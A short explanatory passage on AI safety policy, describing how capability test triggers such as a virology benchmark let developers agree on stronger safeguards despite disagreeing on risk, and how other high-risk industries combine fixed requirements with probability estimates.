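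Triggers let people act together even when they disagree about the risk. One person may think a model that passes a virology test creates a 1% chance of disaster, and another may think 0.1%, but both can accept stronger safeguards in response. Choosing the test still requires judgement. A developer who sets the trigger at the level of an expert virologist, rather than a student, must believe that the models in between are safe enough without the extra safeguards.

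Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine fixed safety requirements with estimates of probability. Fixed requirements are harder to apply to AI, because developers can't yet explain a model's behaviour from its design as an engineer can explain a bridge's. A developer who relies on a trigger can at least publish the probability at which its safeguards would be worth their cost, like the 4% in the example. Critics who think the real probability is higher would then have a specific figure to dispute.
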